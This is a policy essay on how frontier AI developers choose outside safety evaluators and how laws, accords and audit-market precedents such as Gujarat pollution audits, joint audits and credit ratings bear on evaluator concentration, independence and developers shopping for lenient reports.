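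However, requiring more audits of everyday harms doesn't guarantee useful ones. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but according to the Center for Democracy & Technology, its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Different evaluators on one model

No two invited evaluators are known to have run the same tests on the same frontier model and published a comparison. The available cases show how evaluators can complement each other, but not how often they would disagree on the same question.

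Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. METR's later questions led Anthropic to find that training might have put more pressure on the model's written reasoning than the company had thought. Apollo would have struggled to discover this from the model's behaviour alone, and the finding made the other evidence less reassuring.

More recently, Anthropic gave outside reviewers a nearly final version of Claude Mythos 5.1 to examine for several risks, including the risk that the model would act on its own. It disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. Another group then criticised Anthropic's conclusion on those risks in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on LessWrong. The group pointed out that Anthropic had relied largely on subjective evidence and was less confident in its assessment than before.

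These reviewers drew attention to a subject for which Anthropic had disclosed no outside review, and asked for an assessor with access to all the non-public data. They could show that the evidence was weak, but not whether the risk was high. SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological chapter in Anthropic's August risk report is the kind of work they wanted.

A second evaluator can also learn more by changing the test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated a DeepSeek model this year. According to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the model was competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported but did worse on a set the center had chosen in advance and held back. An evaluator that only repeated DeepSeek's tests would have confirmed the more favorable result.

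### The case for having few evaluators

Results from a single evaluator are easier to compare. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* criticizes how often people cite results from different test methods side by side. METR avoids this problem by applying the same time-horizon measure to several developers' models. Anka Reuel told NPR that results vary for more reasons as tests expand from a single model to systems of several agents. If two evaluators each test a different multi-agent system, the systems may appear to differ only because the tests differed.

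Evaluators can agree on common methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, is trying to develop some. But evaluators who use the same methods tend to miss the same flaws, which removes much of the benefit of having several evaluators. They could instead run a small set of common tests and spend the rest of their time on tests they design themselves. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends a similar balance, with some standard tests and others adapted to local languages and uses.

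Fewer evaluators also means fewer organisations that could leak a developer's secrets. If each had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among five evaluators would be about 10%. However, an evaluator that works for four rival developers holds secrets from all of them, so a leak there could do more damage.

Using more evaluators also duplicates work, because each new one takes up the developer's time. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute authorised Scale AI, a data company, to test models on its behalf. Developers could take the tests once and share the results with government institutes around the world, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. This saves a lot of effort, but a mistake in the tests would mislead every institute that relied on them.

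Duplication is especially wasteful when evaluators are scarce. For example, two subjects might have one flaw each, and two evaluators might each have time to examine one subject, with a 60% chance of finding its flaw. If both examine the same subject, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they find 0.72 flaws on average. If they examine different subjects, they find 1.2. Until someone has examined each of the most serious risks once, a second examination of any of them is usually a poor use of the few evaluators available.

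One evaluator may also be able to investigate more deeply than several could. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes Brundage and colleagues' view that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. Developers' staff have limited time to explain their systems, and sharing it among several evaluators might leave each with a superficial understanding. Suppose that doubling this time raised one evaluator's chance of finding a flaw from 60% to 75%. That evaluator would do better than two with a 60% chance each if their misses had a correlation of 0.5, because the chance that at least one of them found the flaw would be 72%. If their misses were unrelated, that chance would be 84%, and the two would do better.

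Competition between evaluators can make scrutiny worse. Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, expects competing auditors to put speed and cost before safety. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency refused to give a package of loans the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor.

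The earlier numbers hold only if a flaw comes to light whenever either evaluator finds it. If a developer needs only one favourable report and can discard the other, a flawed model passes whenever at least one evaluator misses the flaw. This happens 40% of the time with a single evaluator. With two, it happens 52% of the time if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 64% if their misses are unrelated. A developer therefore gains more from choosing between reports when the evaluators differ more.

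## How do laws and buyers choose evaluators?

Almost everywhere, developers choose their own evaluators, so they can pick the more lenient of two. Governments have begun to write rules for AI evaluators, but these mostly settle who is eligible and leave the appointment to the developer, who usually also pays the evaluator. None of the main regimes is known to limit how many times in a row a developer can appoint the same one.

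The table covers four state laws, two federal proposals and two voluntary commitments. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an evaluator that a public authority designates or licenses.

| Regime and status in December 2026 | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who may qualify | Limit on repeat appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted, criteria due by 2028) | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, at market rates | IVOs that the state designates | None |
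| California AB 1405 (enacted, applies from 2029) | The audited company | The audited company | Registered auditors that meet independence rules | None, but auditors can't check their own work |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted, a pilot) | The company, if it wants one | Presumably the company | Up to five IVOs that the state selects | None known |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted, audits from 2028) | The developer | The developer | Competent auditors with no financial interest in the developer | None |
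| FRONTIER Act (bill in committee) | The developer | Presumably the developer | For the largest developers, licensed IVOs | None |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | The developer | Presumably the developer | Licensed IVOs | None known, but licences need renewal |
| White House accord (signed, voluntary) | The developer | Presumably the developer | An "independent external auditor" | None known |
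| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer | Presumably the developer | Experts in the risk with suitable security | None |

### The state laws

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, lets evaluators apply to the state for recognition as independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

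Hiring an IVO is voluntary under this law, according to the California State Senate. A developer might still want one in case it is sued, because a court can consider an audit that followed a standard the state has identified, though the audit doesn't decide the case.

The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers will therefore help set the criteria for who is qualified to evaluate them. They know a lot about what good evaluation requires, but they have learned it largely from the evaluators they already use. The criteria may therefore fit those evaluators' methods better than the method of a group developers don't know.

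AB 1405, its companion law, covers audits of whether a company's controls comply with California law. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct these audits. Registration includes a description of the auditor's methods and certificates but no entrance exam, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so it should be fairly easy for a newcomer.

The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor can't assign someone who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months, which matters to evaluators that recruit from developers, as METR does. An auditor also can't audit a system or process that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.

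This ban on self-review is the closest any of the eight regimes comes to limiting repeat work. If an evaluator spent a year inside a developer and helped redesign the system that monitors the developer's agents, it could not then audit that system, even though it might know the system better than any other outsider. An evaluator that had only tested the system and reported its flaws could return every year.

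Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards automatically satisfy AB 1405's independence rules. This spares them a second set of paperwork, but it also makes compliance easier for accountancy firms than for small AI research groups. The exemption therefore helps firms that are established in accounting but would be new to frontier AI.

Connecticut's HB 5222, from May 2026, is a pilot. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, the state can select up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against standards the state sets. Companies volunteer, and those that pass gain some support for their defence in civil cases. Virginia is only studying whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

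Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to retain an outside auditor every year from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own published safety framework. The developer can reappoint the same auditor each year, so auditors may not have to compete for the work annually.

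The developer may pay the auditor a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would.

### The proposals in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two duties. One would require a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, for any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million. The auditor would not need a licence.

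A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety arrangements were good enough and whether the developer followed them. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it.

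To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. Independence could be hard to show for a firm that earns much of its income from AI companies, and easier for a nonprofit such as METR that refuses their money. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

An IVO could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. It could keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. If enforced, these rules would stop an IVO that does poor work from keeping its place, but officials might hesitate to revoke one of only two or three licences, because the developers would then have nobody to hire.

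The bill's timing is a more basic problem. Very large developers would have to retain an IVO starting one year after the first licence went to an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement", so a single licence could trigger the duty for all of them. If the second licence came 18 months after the first, they would all need the same IVO for at least six months or risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

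Unusually, the bill provides for monitoring of the evaluator market. GAO, which studied audit firm rotation for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment to check an earlier one. It could assign that check to a different IVO, although the bill does not require this.

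LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee since 23 July. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor, the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers. Its targets include Illinois's SB 315, so the state's compulsory audits might never begin.

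*The Great American AI Act* (2026), an earlier U.S. House discussion draft from the same two lead sponsors, dated June, would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation responsible for licensing IVOs. Large frontier developers would have to retain an IVO, according to the lawmakers' summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

The center would relicense IVOs periodically, which would test whether they were still competent, but a competent IVO could keep the same client through any number of license renewals. The draft also lets the center charge IVOs fees to recover its costs. A flat fee would burden a group with ten staff far more than a large consultancy.

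### The White House accord

Six AI companies signed a two-page accord on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it describes four layers of control: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee receives the reports. The accord creates no regulatory requirements.

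*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to find its own auditor, though the accord's steps could later be made law. For now, each company can decide who counts as independent.

After the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will aim for a first board review by the end of January.

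Political acceptability may also matter, though no document lists it as a criterion. In the Bloomberg report *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland writes that officials had been sceptical of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ideological leanings. Many of these groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that officials associate with slowing AI down. A company that wants to please the administration might therefore prefer a consultancy to METR, which would weaken an incumbent for a reason that has little to do with how well it tests.

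### The EU's Code and its tenders

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Code gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories test the most capable models for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, and must normally have independent outside evaluators test them too.

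Under the Code, an outside evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and suitable information security, and must agree to protect the developer's commercial secrets. A developer that can't find such an evaluator may go ahead without one if it started looking early and accounts for the extra uncertainty. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 working days. A developer also doesn't need an outside evaluator if it can show that, for the risk in question, its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process.

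The exception for failed searches gives an evaluator with few competitors less bargaining power, because the developer has a lawful alternative to accepting its terms. But a developer that didn't want outside testing could describe the job so narrowly that nobody qualified, then report that its search had failed. A public call makes this harder to hide, since rejected applicants would know they had applied.

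The EU also buys evaluation work itself. In 2025 its AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, divided into six lots, most of which covered a particular risk. METR advises the office on loss of control, and a consortium that includes FAR.AI advises it on manipulation. Dividing the work by risk lets specialists bid without covering every subject, but it can also leave the regulator with one main supplier for each risk.

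These contracts pay for help with the regulator's methods rather than an assessment of one developer, so the winner gains mostly knowledge it can use in other work. But having advised the regulator is also a strong credential with developers that want an experienced evaluator.

### How neutral criteria favour incumbents

Experience is the most obvious criterion. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both require compliance auditors to have experience "employing or contracting with" experts in the safety of frontier models. This wording covers the organisation's history as well as its current staff. If four senior people left METR to found their own evaluator, they would have done years of relevant work, but their new organisation would have no experience of employing anyone. A large accountancy firm that had once contracted with a single expert might meet the requirement more easily.

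A regulator could read the clause generously and count the founders' own careers toward meeting it. The clause has a sensible purpose, since brilliant researchers may never have managed an audit, but it would cause less trouble if it required the people doing the work to be capable of it.

Security requirements favour incumbents because each developer can set its own. Illinois lets a developer restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to read documents on its premises. An auditor that already has approved staff and a workspace there can start immediately, while a rival must first negotiate these arrangements, even if its security is just as good and another developer has already approved it.

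When deadlines are short, these delays decide which evaluator a company chooses. The accord's signatories had exactly four weeks, including Christmas, between their December meeting and the end of the year. OpenAI and Anthropic already have evaluators working inside their companies and may need to do little more than name one as their auditor. Meta has worked with evaluators less consistently, so it has to find one, agree on confidentiality and screen its staff in that time. A well-known organisation with a standard contract is the easiest choice, and it will be the incumbent by next year.

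Under the FRONTIER Act, once a developer had explained how it would fix the problems identified in a report, the IVO would have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes were adequate. An evaluator with several people permanently inside the company could meet that deadline, but a small one might have to interrupt its work for another client.

Limiting the number of designated evaluators affects concentration more directly. If Connecticut selects five IVOs, its market will count as highly concentrated however they divide the work. A limit is understandable in a pilot, because the state has to supervise everyone it approves. But the five will finish the pilot with an official record that no new applicant can match, and only they will have experience of the state's scheme if it later asks for that.

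### An invented tender

Suppose a developer holds an open competition for its next evaluation and awards 30 of 100 points for earlier work with that developer. The bidders are the incumbent, an evaluator that has worked only with a rival developer, and one that has never worked inside a frontier developer.

| Criterion | Points available | Incumbent | Evaluator from a rival developer | Complete newcomer |
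|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and staff | 50 | 34 | 45 | 48 |
| Price | 20 | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| Earlier work with this developer | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 60 | 62 |

The incumbent wins by 20 points although its methods and staff are the weakest. Without the points for earlier work, the newcomer would win with 62, against 60 for the evaluator from the rival developer and 52 for the incumbent. Any award of more than 10 points for earlier work is enough for the incumbent to win. With the full 30, it needs only 41 of the remaining 70 points to beat a rival that scores all 70.

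Familiarity with the developer has some value, but this tender counts it twice. The newcomer charges more partly because it will have to spend weeks learning the developer's systems. It loses points for the higher price, then another 30 for inexperience. If the incumbent's knowledge would also help it find more flaws, that should show in its proposed methods and earn points under the first criterion.

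The developer could instead give points for earlier work with any frontier developer, awarding 30 to the incumbent and 25 to the evaluator that has worked with the rival developer. That evaluator would then win with 85, ahead of the incumbent on 82 and the newcomer, still on 62. The wider definition would end the incumbent's hold on this developer, but keep the work among evaluators that have already worked with a frontier developer. The same three bids lead to three different winners, depending only on how the developer treats experience.

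The winner also carries the 30-point advantage into the next competition, while the losers have had no chance to earn those points. If the developer never changes its rules, a rival has to score more than 30 points higher on the other criteria combined to win. An outside observer would see the same evaluator win every year, even though the tender is open and the criteria are published.

### Does a legal duty widen the market?

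Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for verification, which they expect to attract engineers, security researchers and auditors, and eventually insurers. They think the talent already exists at METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, and cybersecurity and audit firms, but that there is no system that requires and rewards the work. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

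The strongest argument that audit laws help new evaluators concerns investment. At present, a new evaluator spends months preparing for work that a developer might never offer. A law that requires audits from 2028 gives the evaluator's founders evidence of future demand to show a donor, an investor or a bank. The law also brings in developers that have rarely invited outside evaluators, and a public licence could reassure a developer that has never heard of the evaluator.

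Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, with particularly strong requirements in fields such as health and defence. A developer that wanted government contracts would then need an auditor even if no law required every developer to have one.

The Foundation for American Innovation expects licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) to compete on their records, speed and price, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one. The threat of losing a licence is supposed to keep them rigorous. But developers judge speed and price from their own point of view, which is Scholl's worry about competing auditors. New evaluators also have no record to compete on.

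A legal duty to have AI systems evaluated creates demand immediately, but evaluators take time to train. If only four or five organisations qualify when the duty takes effect, every developer has to choose among them, and a developer that can't postpone the evaluation has little power to refuse their terms. Those organisations then gain new clients and official track records before anyone else has a licence.

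The number of buyers also limits how many evaluators can have clients. If six companies came under the FRONTIER Act's stricter duty, they would need at least 12 reports a year in total. But if each retained one IVO, at most six IVOs could have a client at any time, however many held licences. With six equal shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 1,667, just under the threshold for high concentration. If two of the companies chose the same IVO, the index would rise to about 2,222.

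Subcontracting would leave some work for other evaluators. The bill lets an IVO pass specialised parts of an assessment to another organisation while remaining responsible for the whole. SecureBio could assess biology without also assessing hacking, and a newcomer could gain experience inside a developer without winning the main appointment. However, the main IVO would choose the subcontractors, and it might not want to train a future competitor.

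Financial audit is a discouraging precedent. US public companies have needed audited accounts since the 1930s. That requirement created a large profession in which hundreds of smaller firms audit smaller clients, but the Big Four still audit nearly all the large ones. The FRONTIER Act's stricter duty would not create a similar market of smaller clients, because only the largest developers would need an IVO.

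A guaranteed market could still improve scrutiny. An evaluator has less reason to soften a report for its current client if it knows another developer must hire someone next month. If it takes no fees, it can use its stronger position to ask for more access or more freedom to publish, which benefits the public. The scarcity that shuts out rivals could therefore make incumbents more independent of developers, but also harder to replace if their work declined.

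Which evaluators get hired depends heavily on how long newcomers have to prepare. Most of the work under the accord will probably go to organisations that developers already know, because almost nobody else could meet its four-week deadline. Illinois has given would-be auditors until January 2028, which is long enough to recruit a team and gain some experience as a subcontractor. But founders might reasonably wait to see whether Congress cancels the audit requirement first.

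## What could keep the market open besides rotation?

Rotation makes a developer change evaluators but lets it choose the next one, so a developer that wants a lenient evaluator can keep finding one. Having someone else choose and pay the evaluator would address this more directly. The best evidence for this approach comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. For the plants in the experiment, the auditor was a private firm that the plant hired and paid. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the plant's air and water. The same firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, so Gujarat already had rotation, at least in its rules.

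The audits were still unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Collecting and analysing the samples properly would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type, so some auditors were probably making up at least part of their readings.

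The researchers and the state's pollution regulator randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system that ran in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

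Auditors reported that 93% of the plants still under the old system met the legal limit for particles in the air. When the colleges repeated the measurements, 59% of readings were over the limit. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below it, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. Auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit, though far fewer than before.

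The plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction, probably because the regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties on anyone else. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Honest audits changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the results, and there is seldom a regulator to act on an AI evaluator's results.

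Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Repeating them would do less good if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win work. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but every plant in the new system got it at the same time.

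The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the result might weaken over time, for instance if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat has since adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that supported the research, the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. As of 2019, officials were still reading the audit reports instead of having measurements repeated at the plants. Nobody had tested this version, which lacked the most direct check for false readings.

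### What assignment would cost in AI

If an outside body assigned AI evaluators at random, an incumbent would have no better chance of getting the next job than any other qualified evaluator. Large evaluators could still do most of the work. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned plants to each audit firm in proportion to its number of certified teams, so the biggest firms got the most plants.

The main cost is that each new evaluator has to learn how the developer works. In the earlier example, a change of evaluator costs the newcomer 40 to start up and the developer 20 to switch, for a total of 60. If four evaluators are equally likely to get the job each year, the developer gets a different one three quarters of the time, which costs 45 a year on average. Three-year assignments reduce the average to 15 a year. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest that assignments longer than one year may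 be better where auditors have a lot to learn about a client.

AI evaluations are also harder to check than pollution readings. Someone could expose invented or careless results by rerunning a fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model and comparing the scores. This would be much less useful for checking an overall judgement that a risk is low, because two honest evaluators can reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

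### A pooled fund

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and three colleagues, sets out how a similar system might work for AI. The law would require AI companies to pay into a fund, with fees based on how much evaluation their systems needed. The fund's administrator would hire and pay licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). A committee whose members served fixed terms and declared their conflicts of interest would oversee who got each job.

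To bid, an evaluator would submit a plan stating the question, the system version, the proposed methods and the evidence it would need. The fund would first reject bids with inadequate methods, staff or security, and compare prices only among the rest. If several evaluators qualified, the fund would rotate the work or hold a competition that did not favour incumbents. The developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not choose the replacement.

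The fund would pay evaluators as they completed each agreed stage of work, regardless of their findings. It would also offer time-limited grants for training, reusable methods and better access to information, from a budget meant partly for new entrants. A separate reserve would pay for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

The precedents for making companies pay for scrutiny they don't control are not very close. US drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products since 1992, but the agency does the reviews itself. US public companies fund the body that oversees their auditors but still choose the auditors. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms. Meta cannot simply take that money back, but the board depends on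 Meta to add more.

The fund would stop the developer from favouring an evaluator it likes, and its grants could help a group that can't afford a first engagement. Incumbents might still win most of the work, because the fund would consider bidders' security, spare capacity and results in earlier quality reviews, and a new organisation would have few review results to show.

A single fund would also be nearly the only buyer. At present, an evaluator that Anthropic turns down can try OpenAI. Under a single fund, an evaluator whose methods the committee disliked would have almost no other buyer for this kind of work. Splitting the committee by subject would reduce this risk, though each part would then have few bidders.

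Rules alone may not get buyers to look beyond the firms they know. EU companies must not exclude an audit firm from a tender merely because it does little work for listed companies, banks and insurers. But in a survey for the European Commission's *Joint Report on developments in the EU market for statutory audit services* (2024), 35% of companies' audit committees had given this rule no specific consideration. Only 13% of tenders were public. In the rest, companies sent the documents to firms they had selected, and a quarter of those tenders went only to the Big Four. An AI fund could avoid such invitation-only tenders by publishing every call for bids.

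### A second evaluator alongside the first

A developer can also use a joint audit to open the work to a newcomer without dismissing the incumbent. Two independent firms plan the work together, divide it, check each other's part and sign a single report for which both are liable. France has required joint audits since 1966, and Denmark required them for listed companies from 1930 to 2004.

Joint audits seem to help smaller firms, although the evidence isn't conclusive. In *Joint Audit*, a review of the research, Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues (2013) found that smaller French firms kept relatively large shares of the market by number of clients. The Big Four still earned much of the money. According to the European Commission, France accounted for 87% of joint audits of listed companies, banks, insurers and similar bodies in 2021. It is also one of 13 EU countries where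 the Big Four are not the four largest firms by number of audits of these bodies, joint or otherwise. But the other 12 have few joint audits or none, so something else must also keep smaller firms in business.

Denmark is a better test because the rule changed within one country. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, studied listed Danish companies from 2002 to 2010 and found that the Big Four's share rose after joint audits stopped being mandatory. The study did not compare Denmark with a country that kept its rules, so the share might have risen anyway.

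Lesage and colleagues found no significant difference in quality, judged by unexplained accruals, between joint and single audits. Joint audits cost more, although the gap shrank over time. Swedish companies that chose joint audits voluntarily had better accounts by this measure, but companies that volunteer for a second auditor may also be more careful in other ways.

The extra cost of joint audits is disputed. Holm and Thinggaard (2014), in *Leaving a joint audit system*, found that Danish companies saved money in the short term by dropping to one auditor, but only if one of the two had dominated the audit. Forvis Mazars' *Audit fees benchmark and market structure of listed public interest entities* (2024) credits joint audits with keeping French fees low relative to companies' revenue. Forvis Mazars is a large firm outside the Big Four, so it benefits when companies must hire a second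 auditor. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) calls the research inconclusive in *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*.

The UK considered pairing large audit firms with smaller ones but never required it. In January 2026 the government scrapped its planned audit reform bill because of the cost to large companies, according to ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026).

A second auditor can achieve little if it does little work or isn't separate from the first. In Denmark, one of the two firms often billed more than 80% of the fees. A 1993 French report found that both auditors belonged to the same network at 20% of the 100 largest companies. France then banned this arrangement, and some of the work moved to smaller firms. A similar rule for AI evaluators would need to cover shared funders and staff as well as shared ownership.

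Two auditors may also each rely on the other. Suppose an evaluator working alone has a 60% chance of finding a flaw, but each of two evaluators working together is less thorough and has a 40% chance. Even if their misses are independent, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 64%, so the developer would pay for two evaluators and learn little more than it would from one.

A dispute over the accounts of Vivendi Universal, a French media company, in the early 2000s shows the value of a second auditor more clearly. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues recount that Arthur Andersen stayed silent about how the company had accounted for one deal, while the smaller joint auditor, Salustro Reydel, disclosed the irregularity with the support of the financial authorities. One case can't show how often this happens, but if Andersen had been the only auditor, nobody would have been there to contradict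 it.

OpenAI's four embedded assessors mostly have separate assignments rather than a joint audit. To open the market, a developer would have to give a newcomer a real share of the work on a subject that an incumbent already assesses. After two years, the incumbent could leave, the newcomer would take the lead, and another newcomer would join. South African law similarly requires joint auditors to leave in different years, so one of them always knows the client. With the earlier numbers, bringing in a newcomer every two years would cost 30 a year in learning and switching, excluding any duplicated work.

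### Making it cheaper to start

A new evaluator's first audit would cost less if the evaluator could read what the incumbent had learned. A handover file could contain the tests the incumbent ran, the settings it used, the questions it asked, the developer's answers and any unresolved disagreements. The incumbent has little reason to prepare a good file for a competitor, so the contract should require one, and the developer or a regulator should own it.

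Suppose a good file reduces the start-up cost from 40 to 15. In the earlier example, a newcomer that expected only one engagement had to charge 140. With the file, it could charge 115. This helps small groups that can't afford to lose money on a first job the most. If the developer also has fewer questions to answer because it knows what the file contains, its switching cost falls too.

It matters who owns the file, because a developer that controlled it could leave out embarrassing material or delay handing it to an evaluator it didn't want. Under the pooled-fund proposal, the body that licenses IVOs would receive the full report and record of each evaluation, including confidential parts. The proposal doesn't say that this body would pass them on to the next evaluator, but it would be able to keep a complete copy. Holding confidential material from every developer would also make it an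 attractive target for attackers.

A file can also pass on the incumbent's mistakes. If it led the newcomer to check the same places, the two evaluators would be more likely to miss the same problems. The newcomer could therefore write its own plan and run a few tests before opening the file, though this would use up some of the time the file was meant to save.

If an evaluator publishes its tasks, rivals can use them straight away, but developers may also train on them, deliberately or by accident. A model can then do well because the answers were in its training data. Evaluators can safely share the software that runs tests, the format of the tasks and a few examples. A public institute could keep the real tasks secret and run them for any qualified evaluator, though it would have to replace any that leaked. Small evaluators could still write their own tasks.

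Separate security checks also hold newcomers back. If six developers each took four weeks to approve an evaluator, getting approved by one after another would take 24 weeks. Kalkar and her colleagues propose that the licensing body or its contractor check evaluators' security. If every developer accepted that result, an evaluator would wait four weeks once. But a mistake in the check would then expose all six developers.

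The same proposal suggests controlled environments in which evaluators could examine sensitive information without freely copying it. Europe's Digital Services Act provides for "data vaults" of this kind for researchers who study large online platforms. If any qualified evaluator could use such a facility, a group of ten people would not need to build its own. Evaluators would still have to do some work inside the developer, because they can't learn from documents alone how staff respond to warnings.

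Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for engagements, mainly so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. Standard terms would also help a newcomer, which could read them in advance instead of negotiating its first contract with a developer's lawyers. They would set a minimum for how freely the newcomer could publish, so it couldn't win work by promising to publish less.

### Are more competitors always better?

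Gujarat's audit firms faced plenty of competition before the experiment. Interviewees told Duflo and colleagues that a plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees, far less than it cost to take the readings. Honest auditors had to compete with firms that saved money by not measuring anything, so an additional firm would have given plants another place to buy a false report.

Competition may also have made credit ratings less reliable. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the market, until a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious competitor. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn compared the two incumbents' ratings across industries and over time as Fitch's market share varied. As Fitch's share grew, the incumbents gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults and matched the returns investors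 demanded less closely.

But Fitch did not enter industries at random. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the corporate bond market and found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they accounted for lasting differences between industries. The evidence that competition itself lowered standards is therefore mixed.

Other evidence also suggests that payment by the rated company affects ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

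Competition is thus more likely to improve AI evaluation if the developer can't choose among the competitors, or can't hide an unfavourable report. A public register could list every engagement when it begins, with its subject and planned methods. If a developer hired two evaluators and published only the more favourable report, outsiders would see that the other was missing. A register would limit shopping for a favourable evaluator but not end it, because a developer could still sound out several evaluators informally before signing a contract.

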